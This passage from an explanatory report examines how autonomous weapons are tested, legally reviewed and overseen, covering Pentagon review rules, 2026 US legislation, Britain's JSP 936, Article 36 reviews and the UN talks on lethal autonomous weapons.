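|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 500 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | 500 | 1,000 |
| Launchers found | 450 | 9 |
| Other vehicles labelled "launcher" | 5 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 47% |

Accuracy is higher in the war, but more than half of the munition's attacks would be on the wrong vehicle. The realistic data that the manual requires must therefore include a realistic mixture of vehicles. If testers use equal numbers of each type of vehicle to save time, they should recalculate precision for the mixture they expect in combat.

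Before fielding, the officials must confirm that soldiers can understand the controls, that someone will monitor the weapon in service, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. They must also confirm that tests assessed its reliability under realistic conditions. The directive sets no minimum score, so they could accept a precision of 47 per cent if they thought the mission justified it. The operational test director's office has a representative on the working group that supports the three officials, but the director is not one of them and cannot veto the weapon. This process would make it harder for officials to remain unaware of bad test results, as the Patriot's commanders may have been, but it does not guarantee that they will act on those results.

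A year later the Army retrains the recogniser for snow. The weapon needs a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the original approval. The Army would probably judge this first, and can ask the working group for advice. It is unclear whether new weights in an otherwise identical network count as a substantial change to the "algorithms". A cautious Army would base its decision on test results and report any large rise in errors in a condition the officials had approved.

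### What is known of the process in practice

The public cannot tell how well the senior review works. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the Congressional Research Service found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the review in the 2012 directive. In January 2023, a Defense Department official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. Some reviews may have taken place in secret, or every autonomous weapon may have qualified for an exemption. Outsiders have no record of any rejected weapon or of how long a review takes.

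KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a report of 14 October by the Government Accountability Office, which investigated the Dhahran failure when it was called the General Accounting Office. The agency surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools for identifying targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Teams are meant to find risks before fielding a system, so this is not a bad sign in itself.

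More worryingly, three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. An autonomous weapon that needs senior approval cannot meet the directive's conditions for fielding without a monitoring plan. Four officials said their requirements were not aligned with the department's six principles for responsible AI, which date from 2021. The principles are not rules, as the director of the review told reporters, and some projects were at an early stage. The sample is also small. Even if the agency had chosen the ten projects at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

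The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. The department agreed with the auditors' recommendations to deal with the understaffing and define its oversight body's responsibilities more clearly.

The independent test office has lost staff, as Schmidt and Guertin noted, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Its duties under the directive and the manual have not shrunk. With fewer people, the office may have to oversee fewer programmes or examine each one less closely, which would leave the armed services judging more of their own weapons.

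A reorganisation of autonomous weapons programmes could have a similar effect. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one office is responsible for both technology development and developmental testing, and a joint task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. In early December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had issued guidance to move the plan forward.

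Putting testers close to operators can help them find problems early. Ding argued that the developers of the Patriot and Aegis heard from users too late, and a task force that trains with the weapons should notice confusing controls quickly. But people with a deployment deadline have a reason to explain away a bad result. An independent office can correct for that if it has enough staff to attend the tests and study the data.

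According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the department buys in quantity. This should eliminate weapons that look good only on paper. It could also favour a drone that hits many targets over one that hits slightly fewer but makes far fewer mistakes, unless someone also counts how often each drone hits the wrong target. Under the directive, using even a prototype in operations counts as fielding, so evidence from combat cannot replace the tests required before fielding.

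### What the 2026 bills would change

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The committee's Republican majority accepted the draft's provisions on autonomous weapons, which closely follow a bill that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier. Liang explains that the provisions would write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for verification, validation and testing.

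The basic standard for tests would hardly change. The independent test office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies, which is almost the directive's wording. The department could no longer remove the standard by itself, however. It can rewrite a directive alone, as the president assumed in setting the 90-day deadline, but repealing a law takes another act of Congress.

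The Senate text would also require ways for operators to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic that a weapon used to select its targets. These records would help investigators determine whether an error came from the weapon's perception or its rules, although for a neural network the sensor data would probably be more informative than the logic.

Perhaps the most valuable addition is a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Accidents are too rare to give good estimates of error rates, but near misses are more common. If ten crews each stop a weapon from firing at a friendly aircraft, a shared record might reveal a fault that each crew had thought was a one-off. For this to work, units would have to trust that reporting a near miss would not end anyone's career.

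The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 5 June. That version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it is less specific and leaves more to the department. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced separate bills, and Senator Mark Kelly introduced another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Senate committee's text includes substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill.

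Part of the pressure for legislation came from a dispute over what AI companies may refuse the Pentagon. According to Liang, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, an American AI company, in February and March 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Liang called the Senate provisions' path through Congress uncertain. Another section of the same bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing. The National Law Review noted in the autumn that only the Senate version contained this section and that the final bill might omit it. If both parts passed, the independent office would have a legal duty to check autonomous weapons, while the command that uses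 them would have authority to test them.

### Does more review cost lives?

The administration argues for faster approval because soldiers without a useful weapon are also in danger. A White House memorandum says that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while the country's competitors kept deploying autonomous weapons. The memorandum still requires testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and orders officials to draft standard methods for them within 120 days. The administration therefore seems to want to speed up testing rather than end it.

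The argument is strongest for defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth told commanders in a memo of 28 September to weigh both the risk of delaying such a defence and the risk of using it. Officials are to issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

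A rough calculation shows when it makes sense to field a weapon before testing is complete. If drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and a new automatic gun would stop them, six soldiers would die during three more months of testing. There might be a 5 per cent chance that the gun has a fault that would make it shoot down a friendly helicopter with 12 people on board during those months, and that the tests would find. Fielding the gun now would then lead to an expected $0.05 \times 12 = 0.6$ deaths, so waiting is much worse. At a base where drones kill one soldier every five years, the same delay would lead to an expected 0.05 deaths, so waiting is better.

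Hegseth is therefore right to count delay as a risk, but the size of that risk depends on the threat at each base. Without some testing, the 5 per cent figure is a guess. An interim approval limited to bases under attack would bring most of the benefit. If the department sent the gun to every base at once, they would all share the same fault, including those with little need for the gun.

The ban on repeated reviews saves time if two services would otherwise run the same test. It is riskier if officials treat a test in Arizona as evidence of how a weapon will perform at a base in Norway. The mine detectors did well in Italy and badly in the United States with the same software and task. For a trained recogniser, officials should treat a new location as a material change until a small local trial shows otherwise.

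Senator Ruben Gallego made the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth a week after the president's order. Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update to the directive risked friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that either could lead an ally to restrict American use of its bases or airspace. He also worried that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an accident with a hastily fielded weapon, and asked whether the department had assessed that possibility. He gave no example, but an enemy who found a condition that reliably makes a weapon attack the wrong target could exploit it to try to get American forces barred from a base.

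Neither side can point to public figures on how long the senior review takes. Supervised defences like the automatic gun are already exempt from it, and the Deputy Secretary can waive it in an emergency, so the counter-drone case gives little reason to weaken the review for offensive weapons. Testing may well be the slow part for those weapons, and cutting testers would make it slower.

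## Legal weapons reviews, British rules and the UN talks

A weapon can pass every engineering test and still be illegal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to review any new weapon it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The review must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Russia and China. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, although the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews.

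The reviewer, usually a government lawyer, checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers, and whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering. She must also decide whether it is indiscriminate, meaning that its users cannot direct it at a military target or limit its effects. This is simple for a rifle, because the soldier chooses the target. If a munition chooses its own targets, the answer depends on how well its recogniser works, which she can learn only from tests. Article 36 does not specify what evidence she needs, set a maximum error rate or require the state to publish its findings.

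### What the lawyer needs from the testers

Suppose the lawyer is reviewing the munition that searches for missile launchers. Its maker reports that it wrongly attacks 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles it passes. She asks for the results by vehicle type and setting, and receives the figures below, which are invented for this example.

| Setting | Lorries wrongly attacked | Tractors wrongly attacked |
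|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 2 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Farmland | 3 of 1,000 | 34 of 1,000 |
| Towns | Not tested | Not tested |

The average error rate is 1 per cent, as the maker reported, but nearly all the mistakes involve tractors on farmland. If the errors are independent, a munition that passes 50 tractors has about a 5 per cent chance of attacking at least one in the desert and an 82 per cent chance on farmland.

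An Article 36 review must determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", so the lawyer can approve the munition for the desert, reject it for farmland, and withhold approval for towns until somebody tests it there. Her approval should set limits that a commander can follow, such as a permitted area, a type of target and a maximum time in the air.

The law sets no numerical limit that she can compare with the 2 lorries in 1,000. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and they must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether the desert figures are good enough, but none could make a serious judgement from the maker's average alone.

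The figures also apply to only one version of the software, so the lawyer needs to know which version the testers used, how often the maker plans to change the software, and how anyone will check whether a change has made it worse.

### Does retraining require a new review?

Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but does not define the word. On a strict reading, a retrained recogniser is new because any of its answers may have changed. But weekly software updates would then need 52 reviews a year, and soldiers might have to keep using a version with a known fault until the review of its replacement was finished. On a looser reading, the weapon stays the same until its purpose or capabilities change, so a dangerous update could enter service without a review.

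UN negotiators have looked for wording between the two. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, asks states to review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wanted to delete "significant" because the word could allow permissive interpretations. Deleting it would make the rule cover almost every retraining.

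In September 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that his new draft used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). "Material" may be ambiguous too. In the earlier example of the snow update, the recogniser's mistakes in summer rose from 2.5 to 4.5 per cent of pictures while its overall score improved, so a lawyer could call the update a material change even though its maker could call it an improvement.

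The lawyer could prevent this argument by stating in the original review which error rates the approval relied on. If the weapon was approved on condition that mistakes in summer stayed below 3 per cent, the snow update would need a new review, but an update that left them at 2.5 per cent would not. The testers would need a large set of pictures, because with only 800, a system with a true error rate of 2.5 per cent could test above the limit by chance.

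A weapon that learns during a mission is harder to review because it has no fixed version. Under the 2025 text, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through "real-time machine learning", without human intervention.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's main rules for military AI are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. They cover everything from target recognition to language models in personnel offices, and bind all ministry staff from the first idea for a system until its disposal. Staff must seek legal advice at the start of an AI project and again at any relevant stage.

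The heads of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations are responsible for giving appropriate direction on AI, and may delegate authority only to people with suitable qualifications, experience and resources. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation in the ministry now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees compliance with the ministry's ethical principles. One principle is that AI systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure".

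The "risk owner", the person responsible for a particular risk, must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence is adequate. JSP 936 requires confidence in the system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", but has no scale of dependability and sets no number of trials. A single pass mark would make little sense, because a program that sorts job applications and a munition that selects targets need different evidence. But two risk owners could reach opposite decisions from the same results while both complying with JSP 936.

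The rules are more specific about civilian products. If the ministry buys an autonomous machine designed for civilian use, staff must identify how military conditions differ from those it was built for, and then test how far the AI's performance drops. Although the Air Force recogniser was not a civilian product, a test of this kind would have revealed its failure on overhead pictures.

Staff who cannot meet a requirement may adapt it, but they must assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note calls the publication in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Putting the rules into effect is still difficult, and *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical problems.

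### One claim in an assurance case

Risk owners need a way to tell whether test reports support the decision they must make. Def Stan 00-056, a British defence safety standard that JSP 936 lists as relevant, calls for a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. To build one, engineers state a claim, divide it into smaller claims that together imply it, and attach evidence to each. They should also record what would undermine each part.

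One example is the claim that, in daylight over an approved stretch of desert, the munition wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 100 of the civilian vehicles it passes.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser meets the limit in trials | 299 independent passes over civilian vehicles without an attack | Many passes over the same lorry |
| The trials resemble real use | A survey of traffic in the approved area | Buses that use the road but were not in the trials |
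| The munition stays within its area and hours | A proof for the monitor, plus flight tests | False satellite navigation signals |
| Soldiers launch the version that was tested | A software check before each launch | An update installed after the trials |

Under the zero-failure rule, 299 passes without a failure are enough to support the first row, but only that row. The other rows connect the test result to the war, and the whole claim fails if any of them is wrong. If the risk owner has a 5 per cent doubt about each row, the total doubt about the claim could be as high as 20 per cent.

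She also has to decide whether the claim is strong enough. With an error rate just under 1 in 100, a munition that passed 40 civilian vehicles would have about a one-in-three chance of attacking at least one of them. She could therefore accept every row of the table and still refuse to let the army use the weapon.

### What the UN text contains

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The group met for 30 days over three years to write "elements" of a possible agreement. In September 2026 it adopted its final report, which is not binding.

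Under the group's December 2025 text, which preceded the last rounds of bargaining, states "should" make sure that commanders and operators understand what a weapon can and cannot do, through training and testing that includes realistic simulations. Stop Killer Robots wanted to keep this paragraph but was wary of relying on "realistic simulations". The text sets no error rate, number of trials or standard for a good simulation.

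Its limits on use are more concrete. States should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They should use the weapon only against military objects within a defined perimeter and ensure that someone can deactivate it in time. Many of these limits would reduce the damage from a recognition error even if nobody had found the error beforehand.

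The text prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of war), but it does not use the words "predictable" or "reliable". A later draft apparently included them, and the main complaint about the final report was that they had been removed.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day. They removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that people review targets identified by AI. The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also reports that predictability and reliability were removed,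 along with explainability, traceability, and references to design and development. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also complained, at a meeting the following week, that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

In den Bosch had already dropped a paragraph telling states not to manufacture or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" would weaken existing duties.

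The final report retains some protections. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that later meeting, records In den Bosch's summary of them: people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects, and there must be legal reviews and human judgement and control. A United Nations transcript of the last day records the chair explaining that a weapon counts as autonomous if it chooses for itself among a class of targets. An order to attack any launcher of a certain model would therefore fall within the rules, much as it does under the Pentagon's directive.

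A rule about a machine's predictability can give a different result from a rule about its effects. If weapons err independently, a commander can anticipate roughly how many wrong attacks a large force will make, even though nobody can predict which weapons will err. If they all share one hidden fault, a rule about anticipating and limiting effects would forbid their use only if somebody knew about the fault. Traceability might help investigators find such a fault by letting them reconstruct why a weapon attacked.

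### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties held their five-yearly Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

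Early on 21 November, countries at the UN talks agreed that the expert group should spend two more years developing an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The word "instrument" was deliberately neutral. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible (quoted in Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

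The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It pointed to a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, whereas a few opponents can block agreement in Geneva.

### National testing or binding limits

Russia holds that the law of war already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions. It wants each state to choose its own form of human control and argues that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines. Turkey told the expert group that its work should not lead to a binding treaty.

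There is a reasonable case for this view. A weapon that its users cannot aim at military targets is already illegal, whatever technology it contains. A state's own testers know the weapon best, and a treaty that prescribed test methods might be out of date before enough states ratified it.

Existing law does not settle how much testing a state must do before it relies on a weapon. Article 36 does not bind the United States, Israel or Turkey, which are not parties to Additional Protocol I. Turkey stated that it would conduct legal reviews only under its own obligations. Austria warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

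The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for similar bans and controls, and urges governments to act before militaries depend on the weapons. Binding limits on area, duration and number of attacks would give every state's lawyers the same starting point for weapons reviews.

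A ban on unpredictable weapons would need to define "unpredictable" carefully. A ban on any weapon whose individual decisions nobody can foresee would probably rule out every neural network that selects targets, including those that make fewer mistakes than people do. If the ban covered only weapons whose error rates are unknown, a state could comply by announcing that it had measured those rates.

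Outsiders could not check that announcement. The 2025 text encourages states to exchange information about their legal reviews, but only voluntarily and subject to military and commercial secrecy. Turkey added that the final report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. Even Britain, which published the first part of JSP 936, has kept the second part from the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a military AI ethics tool. The Patriot's test reports are still secret more than 20 years after the shootdowns in Iraq.

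States have a good reason for some of this secrecy. An enemy who saw a table showing that a munition confuses tractors with launchers on farmland would know where to hide launchers, or how to make the munition attack civilians. A treaty would not remove the problem, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot tell which software version a drone carries by looking at the outside.

A government could reveal less by publishing its test methods, the number of trials and the settings they covered, while showing the error rates only to close allies or a few cleared inspectors. Outsiders would then know whether the munition had been tested over farmland, but not how well it did. An enemy could still learn something from the list of settings, because the weapon is most likely to behave unexpectedly in those left out.
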